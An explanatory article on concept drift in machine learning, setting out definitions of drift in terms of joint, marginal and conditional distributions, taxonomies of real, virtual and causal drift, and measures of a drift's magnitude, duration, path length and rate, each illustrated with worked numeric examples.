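# Concept drift in machine learning: what it is, what kinds there are, and when a model is out of date

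## What is a concept, and what does it mean for it to drift?

Concept drift is a change over time in the probability distribution behind the data that a machine learning model learns from or is applied to. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a tax office that might train a model to recognise compliant taxpayers. When the law changes, the attributes associated with compliance change too. Most machine learning systems analyse historical data once and then keep the resulting model, which reflects the world as it was at that time.

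### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples that each pair an input X with a label Y, and it produces a model, a rule that assigns a predicted label to any new input. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use the example of someone who follows property news online while looking for a flat. The input is an article and the label is whether this reader finds it relevant. Articles on dwelling houses usually are relevant, and articles on holiday homes usually are not. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that the input is just the article's topic and that these probabilities hold:

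| Topic | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwelling houses | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Holiday homes | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells form the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of topic and label. The totals in the right-hand column and bottom row are the marginal distributions P(X) and P(Y). Dividing each cell by its row total gives the conditional distribution P(Y|X), the distribution of labels for each topic. For example, an article on dwelling houses is relevant with probability 0.54/0.60 = 0.9, and one on holiday homes with probability 0.04/0.40 = 0.1. Dividing by column totals instead gives P(X|Y), the mix of topics within each label. Multiplying either conditional distribution by the corresponding marginal gives the joint distribution again: P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y).

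A loss measures how badly a model does on one observation. In classification, it is usually 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk is its expected loss, which under this 0–1 loss equals the probability of misclassification, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. A news filter that passes articles on dwelling houses and blocks the rest errs in two cells, with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, so its risk is 0.10. No rule that uses only the topic has a lower risk, because the filter picks the more probable label for each topic.

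The learning algorithm has only a finite set of examples, not the table itself. Generalizing from those examples to future articles relies on the assumption that all observations, during training and afterwards, are independent draws from one fixed distribution P(X,Y). Independence means that one article and its label carry no information about the next. A fixed distribution means that the table doesn't change. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* states that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training distribution relates to the later one.

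### Streams, late labels and test-then-train error

Webb and colleagues define a data stream as a data set whose elements carry time stamps. In the standard application, a system has the data up to some moment, and its model must work on later data. Many authors add that the stream is too large to store, so an algorithm can use each observation only once. In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) call that restriction somewhat arbitrary, since memory and computing power are far less scarce than when the field began.

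Gama and colleagues describe learning on a stream as a loop. The current model predicts a label for the new input. After some time the true label arrives and reveals the loss. The algorithm can then use the pair to update the model or leave the model unchanged. The wait for the true label varies a great deal. A food retailer learns the true sales figure at the next time step, whereas a lender who predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait out the year. Hofer, Krempl and colleagues (2023), in *Models for Drift Adaptive Scoring*, call this wait "verification latency". During it, the lender can observe changes in P(X) among new applicants but has no labels from them with which to check P(Y|X).

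The same loop yields the field's usual measure of performance. Test-then-train error, also called prequential or interleaved error, is the error of a model on each new observation, measured before the model learns from it. Over n observations the accumulated loss is

S = f(ŷ₁, y₁) + f(ŷ₂, y₂) + … + f(ŷₙ, yₙ),

where ŷ is the predicted label, y the true one and f the loss; S/n is the average. Every observation serves first as a test and then as training material, so nobody has to set a separate test set aside. Cross-validation, the common procedure for static data, divides the observations at random into training and test parts and would mix the past with the future.

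An error rate averaged over the whole stream reacts slowly to drift. Suppose the news filter misclassifies 100 of its first 1,000 articles. Then the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays, and the filter misclassifies 90 of the next 100. The running average rises only from 10% to 17%, even though the recent error rate is 90%. Gama and colleagues warn that averaging can hide how an algorithm adapts, and they describe variants that count only a sliding window of recent observations or give older losses less weight.

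Test-then-train remains standard practice, and Gower-Winter and Krempl use it on 24 real and semi-real streams. They include a baseline that repeats the last label, because neighbouring labels in a stream are often similar. Where that baseline does well, a low test-then-train error is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the inputs. The baseline's success also suggests that the observations are not independent, whether or not their distribution drifts.

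### From sets and functions to distributions

Early work on drift treated a concept as a category with a definition. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, studied learners that try to describe such a category by its features. For example, a learner might predict rain from a low barometer together with high winds. Most researchers had assumed that the categories were stable. Schlimmer and Granger gave two counterexamples. A fox has to revise its model of prey when the rabbits' coats turn brown in summer, and the old signs of rain may fail after a volcanic eruption.

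A program called STAGGER learned to classify objects that came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, while the definition of the category changed twice. The category first contained small red objects, then objects that were green or circular, and finally objects of medium or large size. Each definition is a function from inputs to labels, so drift here means that one function replaces another. Of the 27 possible kinds of object, the first and second definitions label 16 differently, and the second and third label 13 differently. STAGGER's performance fell immediately after each change and then recovered. Recovery took considerably longer when the program had received more than four times as much training on each definition.

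Schlimmer and Granger knew that real labels are inconsistent, since the same barometer reading and wind are sometimes followed by rain and sometimes not. They treated the exceptions to a correct description as noise. After a failed prediction, the learner therefore has to determine whether the cause was noise or the beginning of drift, a problem they also took up in *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986).

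*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) attributes drift to hidden context, a circumstance that affects the label but is missing from the inputs. For example, "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. The paper's real-world case was a system that distributed work among computers. Whether a machine counted as overloaded depended on its mix of disk, processor and memory demands, but the system could observe only queue lengths. The same queue lengths could therefore need different labels at different times.

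Theoretical work that Widmer and Kubat review measures the extent of drift as the probability that two successive concepts disagree on a randomly drawn example. For STAGGER's first change, this probability is 16/27, or about 0.59, if all 27 kinds of object are equally common. It depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the two concepts. If a concept jumps at random between "everything is positive" and "everything is negative" after each example, no learner can track it, so theorists restrict how large or how frequent the changes may be.

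Hidden circumstances also differ between people at the same time. Spam is user-specific, as *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* points out, so a message that one person discards may be welcome to another. The older meaning of "concept" cannot account for such differences. Webb and colleagues trace that meaning to definitions by extension, in which a concept is a set of objects, and they find problems with both readings of "object". On the first reading, the set contains kinds of object, described by their input values. All objects with the same values must then have the same label, which makes the concept a function from X to Y. But a tenth of the articles on dwelling houses in the table are irrelevant, which no function of the topic can express.

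Suppose instead that the set contains individual objects. In many data streams, each object appears only once. A patient may have a condition at one visit and not at the next, so the object to classify is the visit, not the patient. Two different months have no visits in common, so comparing their sets cannot show whether the concept has changed.

Defining a concept as the function that maps each input to its most probable label would miss some changes that increase a model's risk. If the reader becomes choosier, and the probability that an article on dwelling houses is relevant falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the most probable label is still "relevant". The function therefore stays the same, although the filter's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

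Another line of work started from distributions, with *The Impact of Changing Populations on Classifier Performance* (Kelly, Hand and Adams, 1999) as its reference point. According to Webb and colleagues, Kelly, Hand and Adams observed that P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) may each change over time. They considered changes in P(Y|X) the most important because the model must then be updated to stay accurate. Later authors defined a concept as P(Y) together with P(X|Y). These two determine the joint distribution P(X,Y) and are determined by it, so Gama and colleagues' shorter definition of a concept as P(X,Y) is equivalent. Webb and colleagues adopted this definition, and for unlabeled data they define the concept as the distribution of the observations.

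### The standard definition

Write P_t(X,Y) for the concept at time t. Concept drift occurs between times t and u when

P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y).

Concept drift occurs when the probability of at least one combination of input and label changes. This definition includes changes in P(Y|X), called real drift, and changes in P(X), called virtual drift.

Papers from 2026 still use this definition, with small variations. Gower-Winter and Krempl compare each time step with the next, while *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) compares times t and t + w. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start and an end, where the distributions differ, and calls the distance between them the drift's width. When time runs in discrete steps, these versions give the same result on whether a stream contains any drift, because two distant times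 can differ only if two neighbouring steps between them differ. They may give different results for a particular stretch. For example, public transport use can follow the same distribution on two successive Mondays but a different one on the weekend between them, so comparing the Mondays shows no drift, while comparing each day with the next does.

For streams without labels, *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) assumes independent observations X₁, X₂, …, each from its own distribution D_i, and defines drift as D_i ≠ D_j for some i and j. This keeps the textbook assumption of independence but drops the assumption of a single fixed distribution. A drawback is that there is usually only one observation from the distribution at any given moment, and some researchers prefer to define drift through a process that also includes the times at which observations arrive.

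Some authors define concept drift more narrowly. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025), a study of models that estimate what students know, uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Under this definition, a change in only the mix of inputs is not concept drift, although it is under the standard definition.

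Dataset shift is the counterpart of drift for a fixed training set and a fixed test set. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as P_tr(X,Y) ≠ P_tst(X,Y), where "tr" stands for the training data and "tst" for the data the model is used on. They recommended the term because the literature used many names for the same idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". Dataset shift does not require time to pass. For example, a classifier trained in one laboratory may fail on data from another. A lender's records can also differ from the full pool of applicants because they leave out those whom an earlier model rejected.

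### Changed data and outdated models

None of these definitions involves a model. A model with fixed parameters gives the same prediction for the same input however much the world changes, so "the data have changed" and "the model is out of date" are separate claims. The news filter shows how one can be true without the other. The table adds the choosier reader and two changes that Gama and colleagues describe: a crisis that brings more articles on dwelling houses, and the purchase of a house. The numbers are again invented.

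| Situation | Share of articles on dwelling houses | Of these, relevant | Of articles on holiday homes, relevant | Risk of the old filter | Lowest risk of any rule based on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Housing crisis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Choosier reader | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| House bought | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

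All three changes are drift. After the crisis, the filter works as well as it did before. When the reader becomes choosier, the filter's risk more than doubles, but no other rule based on the topic would do better. In this case P(Y|X) has changed, yet an update would gain nothing, contrary to the reasoning that Webb and colleagues attribute to Kelly, Hand and Adams. A new model would beat the old one only after the purchase of the house, and this kind of change is one meaning of "model drift".

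A model can also perform poorly without any drift. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, note that accuracy may drop because the training examples never covered part of the input space. The model had this flaw from the start, but the errors appear only when inputs from that part arrive.

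## Which part of the distribution has changed?

A housing crisis and the purchase of a house both change P(X,Y), so both count as concept drift under the standard definition. Most taxonomies distinguish such cases by which part of the distribution changes: P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) or P(X|Y).

P(Y|X) and P(X) together determine P(X,Y), so any drift changes at least one of them. The same holds for P(X|Y) and P(Y), so every drift changes at least two of the four distributions. The housing crisis changes all of them except P(Y|X). The larger share of articles on dwelling houses, a change in P(X), raises the share of relevant articles, P(Y), from 0.58 to 0.74. Among the relevant articles, the share on dwelling houses, part of P(X|Y), rises from 0.93 to 0.97. Webb and colleagues note that P(Y) cannot change unless P(Y|X) or P(X) does.

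### Real, virtual and pure drift

Between times t and u, real and virtual drift occur under these conditions:

real drift: P_t(Y|X) ≠ P_u(Y|X)

virtual drift: P_t(X) ≠ P_u(X)

Webb and colleagues use the names "class drift" and "covariate drift". Their example of virtual drift is a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic factors while the demographics of its customer base change.

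Every drift is real or virtual, and many are both. Pure real drift leaves P(X) unchanged, as when the newsreader buys a house, while pure virtual drift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, as in the housing crisis. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), there is no real drift if the time of observation adds no information about the label once the input is known.

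Comparing P(Y|X) at two times makes sense only for inputs that occur at both. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, describe a car detector whose training images all come from sunny days. A car in snow is still a car, but the training distribution contains no snowy images, so P(Y|X) can't be estimated for them from that distribution. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, rules out such cases by assuming that anything with probability zero in the old distribution also has probability zero in the new one. He calls this a rather strong assumption.

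*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) instead defines virtual drift as the arrival of data from a part of the input space that was absent or rare before, while all earlier inputs keep their classification. In "zoom-in" virtual drift, the data concentrate on a region that the old concept covered only sparsely. In "expansionary" virtual drift, they reach a region that it did not cover at all. A model may need an update in either case, even though the rule that links inputs to labels is the same. A later section discusses when virtual drift harms a model.

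### Drift in part of the input space or in all of it

Real drift need not affect every input. The affected inputs form the set

{x : P_t(Y=y | X=x) ≠ P_u(Y=y | X=x) for at least one label y}.

Webb and colleagues define the scope of a drift as the proportion of the input domain for which the class probabilities change. They call it subconcept drift if the probabilities change for only some inputs, and full-concept drift if they change for all of them. A new form of fraud causes subconcept drift, because the probability of fraud changes only for transactions that fit the new scheme. The same is true when the news reader becomes choosier, because only articles on dwelling houses become less relevant. Buying a house causes full-concept drift, because it reverses the reader's interest in both topics.

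The affected region is easiest to see when people change a written rule. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, gives the example of a rule that applies to amounts above 5,000 until the threshold is lowered to 3,000. If the rule marks suspicious transactions, one of 4,000 gets a new label, while those of 2,000 and 6,000 keep theirs. No transaction has changed, so this is pure real drift. Lamaakal built a system that compares the old rule with the new one and re-examines only the records that the revision could affect. Across his benchmark it reprocessed 14.7% of the stored records, and an update took 179 seconds on average, against 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. The saving depends on having the revised rule, which is rare in work on drift, where the learner usually has to infer the change from data.

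Scope counts inputs, not observations. If most transactions lie between 3,000 and 5,000, a drift of narrow scope changes most of the labels.

Virtual drift can also be local. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a case in which one of the two clusters of inputs that make up a class becomes more common. P(X), P(Y) and the mix of inputs within that class all change, but the mix within the other class does not.

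### New classes

A new class y appears between times t and u if

P_t(Y=y) = 0 and P_u(Y=y) > 0.

Webb and colleagues give the example of a business that predicts which option a visitor to its web page will select, and then adds a new option. The drift is real if visitors with the same characteristics as earlier ones now choose the new option, because its probability for them was previously zero and so P(Y|X) has changed. If only a previously unseen kind of visitor chooses it, P(X) has changed, and P(Y|X) may stay the same for the earlier inputs.

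Research on continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, concentrates on unseen inputs. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) therefore uses "virtual concept drift" for the arrival of samples from unknown classes. The term fits a digit recogniser that was trained only on zeros and ones and then receives a seven, but not the web page if the new option draws clicks from existing customers.

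### Two products and their defects

Webb and colleagues use an example to criticise an earlier taxonomy. A factory makes products a and b in equal numbers. At first, a tenth of each is defective. The factory then improves product a, halving its defect rate. The input X is the type of product, and the label Y is whether the item is defective.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate of product a | 0.10 | 0.05 |
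| Defect rate of product b | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a defective a | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Probability of a sound a | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| Probability of a defective b | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Probability of a sound b | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Overall defect rate | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Share of a among defective products | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Share of a among sound products | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Each joint probability is half the corresponding conditional one, because each product makes up half of output. Product a's share of defective items falls from 0.050/0.100 = 1/2 before the improvement to 0.025/0.075 = 1/3 after it. P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes only for product a, so this is both pure real drift and subconcept drift.

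Moreno-Torres and colleagues define "prior probability shift" as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. This change does not qualify, because P(X|Y) changes too. For prior probability shift to lower the overall defect rate to 0.075, the rates of both products would have to fall to 0.075.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues divide classification problems into those where the inputs cause the label, written X→Y, and those where the label causes the inputs, written Y→X. They place credit card fraud in the X→Y group, since the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis usually belongs to the Y→X group, since the disease causes the symptoms. They define prior probability shift only for Y→X problems. Its counterpart in X→Y problems is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.

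Webb and colleagues find both conditions too strict. Many real tasks mix inputs that cause the label, inputs that the label causes, and inputs that merely share a cause with it, and many learning algorithms use only the correlations anyway. But the defect example supports their criticism less than it seems to, because they treat "prior probability shift" as another name for real drift, whereas Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve it for a particular change in P(Y). The older taxonomy does cover the factory example. If the type of product influences defects, it is an X→Y problem in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call "concept shift".

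### When the classes become more or less common

Prior probability shift usually involves real drift as well. Bayes' rule gives the odds of label y against label y′ for an input x:

P(y|x)/P(y′|x) = [P(x|y)/P(x|y′)] × [P(y)/P(y′)].

If P(X|Y) stays the same, a change in P(Y) multiplies the odds of one class against the other by the same factor for every input that can occur in both. Suppose that 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a fever. When 10% of patients are ill, a feverish patient is ill with probability 0.08/0.17, or 47%. If an epidemic raises the share of ill patients to 50%, the probability becomes 0.40/0.45, or 89%. The most probable label for a feverish patient changes from "healthy" to "ill", although fever is as common within each group as before.

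Some authors still classify such changes as virtual. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) counts every type of drift except a change in P(Y|X) as virtual. It also says that virtual drift doesn't move the boundaries between classes, but the epidemic does move the boundary. A change in P(Y) with fixed P(X|Y) leaves P(Y|X) the same only if no input can come from more than one class. González and colleagues construct such a case, with positive examples spread evenly over one interval and negative examples over another that doesn't overlap it. A change in the class shares then meets the conditions on the distributions for both prior probability shift and covariate shift. To distinguish the two, González and colleagues require P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift.

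*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, without new labels, the data may not reveal which of the two has happened. In the epidemic, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 45%, which either kind of shift can explain perfectly. An observer who assumes prior probability shift infers that 50% of patients are now ill. An observer who assumes covariate shift keeps the old probabilities of illness, 47% with a fever and 2% without, and infers that 22.5% are ill.

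Mistaking one kind of shift for another can lead to choosing a method that works poorly. González and colleagues tested methods that estimate how common each class is in unlabelled data. Many methods that worked well under prior probability shift did not work well under other kinds of shift, and no method worked well under every kind they simulated.

A weaker assumption that has been proposed is factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio of new to old probability for each pair (x, y) is a factor that depends on x times a factor that depends on y. Tasche explains that this allows covariate shift, label shift (another name for prior probability shift) or one followed by the other. The factory example still doesn't satisfy it. Both ratios for product b are 1, so the factor for defective products would have to equal the factor for sound ones. The two ratios for product a would then also be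 equal, but they are 0.5 and about 1.06.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which P(X) and P(Y|X) both change in an X→Y problem, or P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change in a Y→X problem. They considered such shifts rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) disputes that they are rare, because moving all inputs in one direction can change both P(X) and P(Y|X). For example, if a thermometer starts to read one degree too high, the readings rise, and a reading of 38 degrees indicates a healthier patient than before. Many sensor faults change what a given reading means, so they aren't covariate shift, although González and colleagues give a damaged sensor as an example of it.

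### Clashing names

Usage still varies despite the terms that Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed. They had found even "covariate shift" defined as a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of its common meaning. Cossu and colleagues report that "virtual drift" first meant a change in P(X) that makes a model update necessary, and later a change in P(Y) or P(X|Y) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" as synonyms for virtual drift. The table translates the most common terms into those used here.

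| Term | Meaning | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Virtual drift | Some authors, according to Hinder and colleagues |
| Concept drift | Any change in P(X,Y) | Webb and colleagues |
| Concept drift | Real drift only | Some authors, according to Hinder and colleagues |
| Concept drift | The need to change a model because the concept has changed | Cossu and colleagues |
| Covariate shift | Pure virtual drift in problems where inputs cause labels | Moreno-Torres and colleagues |
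| Covariate shift | Pure virtual drift, whatever the causal direction | Barboza and colleagues |
| Concept shift | Pure real drift where inputs cause labels; where labels cause inputs, a change in the inputs within classes while P(Y) stays the same | Moreno-Torres and colleagues |
| Concept shift | Real drift | *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* |
| Concept shift | Abrupt drift | Some authors, according to Hinder and colleagues |
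| Label shift, target shift, prior probability shift | A change in P(Y) while the inputs within each class keep their distribution | Tasche |
| Prior probability shift | Real drift | Webb and colleagues |
| Distribution shift | Any change in P(X,Y) | Tasche |
| Distributional shift | Real drift | Barboza and colleagues |

A paper's formula for drift is therefore a more reliable sign of what it means than the term it uses. A report that a stream has no "concept drift" may mean that no part of the distribution has changed, or only that P(Y|X) has not.

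### Drift by cause

The categories so far describe how a distribution differs, and they leave open what made it change. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by its origin, using structural causal models. Such a model computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term:

X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i).

Here pa_i stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of X_i. The function f_i is the mechanism that produces X_i, and the noise terms U_i are independent of one another. The model can be drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The label Y is one of the variables and has its own mechanism, f_Y. Drift is any change in this model.

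| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of a variable with no causes inside the model | Weather patterns shift in a model of energy demand |
| Endogenous | The mechanism of a variable inside the model | Doctors prescribe a different dose for the same symptoms |
| Target | The mechanism of the label itself | Patients become resistant to a drug |
| Confounder | A common cause of an input and the label | A hospital starts to receive milder cases |
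| Structural | Which variables are direct causes of which | A tax begins to affect demand that used to depend only on price |

Barboza and colleagues match exogenous drift with virtual drift and the other four types with real drift, but their own results show that this match doesn't always hold. They prove that if f_Y stays the same, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same too. So if the inputs include all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, an endogenous drift among the inputs changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), which makes it purely virtual drift.

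Under confounder drift, P(Y|X) can change while the mechanism behind Y stays the same. In an example from Barboza and colleagues, patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. To illustrate with invented numbers, doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and treatment raises the probability of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 in severe cases and from 0.7 to 0.9 in mild ones. The share of severe cases then falls from one half to one fifth, and nothing else changes.

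| | Half of cases severe | One fifth severe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of severe cases among treated patients | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recovery among treated patients | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Recovery among untreated patients | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Recovery if doctors treated everyone | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Let X be the treatment, Y recovery and C severity. The probability of recovery among patients with treatment x is an average over severity:

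P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c|x).

The mechanism fixes P(y|x,c), but the weights P(c|x) change because fewer of the treated patients are now severe cases. In a model whose only input is whether a patient was treated, the treatment first looks harmful and later looks helpful, although it adds 0.2 to the probability of recovery throughout. The overall result of treating everyone also changes, as the last row of the table shows, because the patients are healthier to begin with.

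If severity were one of the inputs, the same event would be pure virtual drift, because P(Y|X,C) is constant. Whether drift is real or virtual therefore depends on which variables the model receives. The same is true of Widmer and Kubat's hidden contexts.

### What the simulated streams showed

To compare the types of drift, Barboza and colleagues used their stream generator, CaDrift, which draws each observation from a structural causal model and changes a chosen part of that model at set times. They designed three causal graphs and generated streams of 20,000 observations with a drift every 2,000, restoring the original concept before each new drift. They then measured changes in P(X), estimated changes in P(Y|X) with a logistic regression classifier, and recorded the test-then-train accuracy of a decision tree that learns from the stream.

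| Type of drift | Change in P(X) | Estimated change in P(Y\|X) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Yes | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | Yes | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Target | No | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Varies | Varies | Varies |

In Barboza and colleagues' summary, target drift stands out because P(X) stays the same. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift differ from one another only in how much accuracy falls, and those ranges overlap. The summary therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that each type leaves a characteristic signature.

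In the second graph, P(Y|X) cannot have changed under exogenous drift, because the model's inputs include all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. The estimated change probably comes from the estimator. Logistic regression draws straight boundaries, while the simulated classes have irregular ones, so the best straight approximation changes when the inputs move to another region.

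The third graph contains variables that the label influences, much as a disease produces symptoms. In this graph, target drift did not substantially reduce accuracy when the mechanisms were linear, apparently because the decision tree could rely on the label's effects instead of its causes. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers cut the link between the label and one of those effects. When they combined target drift with another type, accuracy fell further than under one type alone, while P(X) still changed as it typically does under the other type.

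They also applied the generator to a real stream of Australian electricity prices. An algorithm inferred a causal graph from the first half of the data, and the generator used the graph to produce artificial observations for extra training. With 10,000 of these, one learner's accuracy on the next 500 real observations rose from 80.2% to 83.3%. When labels arrived late, the same number of artificial observations lowered another learner's accuracy on the next 100 real observations from 71.8% to 61.0%. Neither result shows that the graph is correct, since artificial data can help a learner just by reproducing correlations.

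### What observed data cannot supply

In a simulation, the researcher knows the graph and chooses which mechanism to alter, but with real data both are unknown. Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that different signatures don't by themselves identify which mechanism changed. Inferring it may require assuming that no common cause is missing from the data, that the independences in the data reflect the graph, and that mechanisms change independently of one another. Real data streams seldom meet these conditions, especially when confounders are hidden.

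Someone who saw only the hospital's treatments and recoveries would observe that doctors treat fewer patients, 32% instead of 50%, and that recovery among the treated rises from 0.58 to 0.70. The same figures could come from a hospital where severity plays no role, but where doctors have become more selective and the effects of the treatment have changed. The first hospital would have confounder drift, and the second a mixture of endogenous and target drift. More data on treatments and recoveries would not distinguish the two cases.

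Randomised trials before and after the change would show whether severity is responsible. If it is, the recovery rate in both trials is 0.20 higher for treated patients than for untreated ones. In the other hospital, the difference rises from −0.04 to about +0.02.

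## How does drift unfold over time, and how large is it?

The types of drift described so far are defined by comparing the concept before a change with the concept after it. They don't specify how far apart the two are, how long the change took or what happened in between. Webb and colleagues proposed four measures of these properties in *Characterizing Concept Drift*: magnitude, duration, path length and rate. All except duration are calculated using a distance between probability distributions.

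### Distances between distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes z:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|.

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Over the news reader's four combinations of topic and label, it is 0.20 for the housing crisis, 0.12 when the reader becomes choosier and 0.80 when the reader buys a house. The housing crisis is therefore a larger drift than the reader becoming choosier, although only the second of these increased the filter's risk.

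Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P,Q) = √[½ Σ_z (√P(z) − √Q(z))²].

Like the total variation distance, the Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1, but it gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. If the probability of "yes" rises by 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.1 wherever the rise starts. The Hellinger distance is 0.08 for a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.23 for a rise from 0 to 0.1, when "yes" never occurred before the change.

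Webb and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, because the best one may differ between applications, but they recommend a metric. With a metric, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and a detour through C is never shorter than the direct route. Total variation and Hellinger distance are metrics, but Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is not, because its value can change when the two distributions are swapped.

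Neither metric reflects how far apart the outcomes themselves are. If a thermometer that always read 20 degrees now always reads 21, both distances are 1, just as they would be if it now always read 90. In *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, Webb, Lee and colleagues mention Wasserstein distance as an alternative, which does depend on how far the readings have moved.

### Magnitude, duration, path length and rate

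Let D(t,u) be the distance between the concepts at times t and u. For the period from t to u, the measures are:

magnitude = D(t,u)

duration = u − t

path length = lim_{n→∞} Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} D(t + k(u−t)/n, t + (k+1)(u−t)/n)

average rate = path length / duration

To find the path length, we divide the period into n equal steps, add up the distances across the steps, and let n grow. Suppose that over ten days the probability that a customer accepts an offer rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.3. For a yes/no variable, total variation is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The magnitude, which compares only the first and last days, is therefore 0.1. The path length is five times as large, at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the average rate is 0.05 per day.

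Webb and colleagues also define the rate of drift at a single moment as the distance across a very short interval divided by the interval's length. At a sudden jump this rate is infinite, because the distance stays the same while the interval shrinks.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* measures the length of a transition by the number of samples that arrive until the new concept is established, rather than by time. By that measure, a one-day change is much longer for a busy web shop than for a quiet one.

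### Categories and their conditions

Webb and colleagues define the usual categories by treating a stream as a series of stable concepts with periods of drift between them. A concept is stable if it stays exactly the same for at least a user-chosen time φ. In the table, one stable concept ends at time e and the next begins at time s. The names are the most common ones in the field, with Webb and colleagues' own terms in quotation marks where they differ.

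| Category | Condition | What the user chooses, besides φ |
|---|---|---|
| Minor drift | D(e,s) < γ | Distance, γ |
| Major drift | D(e,s) ≥ γ | Distance, γ |
| Abrupt drift | s − e ≤ δ | δ |
| Extended drift | s − e > δ | δ |
| Drift in small steps ("gradual") | D(t, t+ν) ≤ μ for every t from e to s − ν | Distance, ν, μ |
| Incremental drift | D(e,t) ≤ D(e,u) and D(t,s) ≥ D(u,s) whenever e < t < u < s | Distance |
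| Gradual drift ("probabilistic") | P_t = (1 − f_t)P_e + f_t P_s, where f_t rises from 0 to 1 | Nothing |
| Recurring drift | Two separate stable periods have the same concept | Nothing |
| Cyclical drift | Each stable concept returns after i stable periods, in the same order | Nothing |

A stock market crash is an example of abrupt drift, and a recession is an example of extended drift. After a minor abrupt drift, it may be best to keep the old model and refine it, but after a major one it may be better to train a new one.

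The condition for small steps holds automatically if the whole drift takes less time than ν, because there is no t to check. With ν set to one day, even a complete reversal within an hour would count as drift in small steps.

### Two meanings of "gradual"

In most recent papers, gradual drift means that observations come from both the old and the new concept, and increasingly from the new one. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* uses the word this way, and so do Barboza and colleagues, who describe two causal models coexisting during the transition. Webb and colleagues call this "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any drift in small steps, whatever its direction. The customers' change from 0.2 to 0.5 and back to 0.3 can be gradual in their sense but not in the first, because no mixture of the old concept (0.2) and the new one (0.3) gives 0.5.

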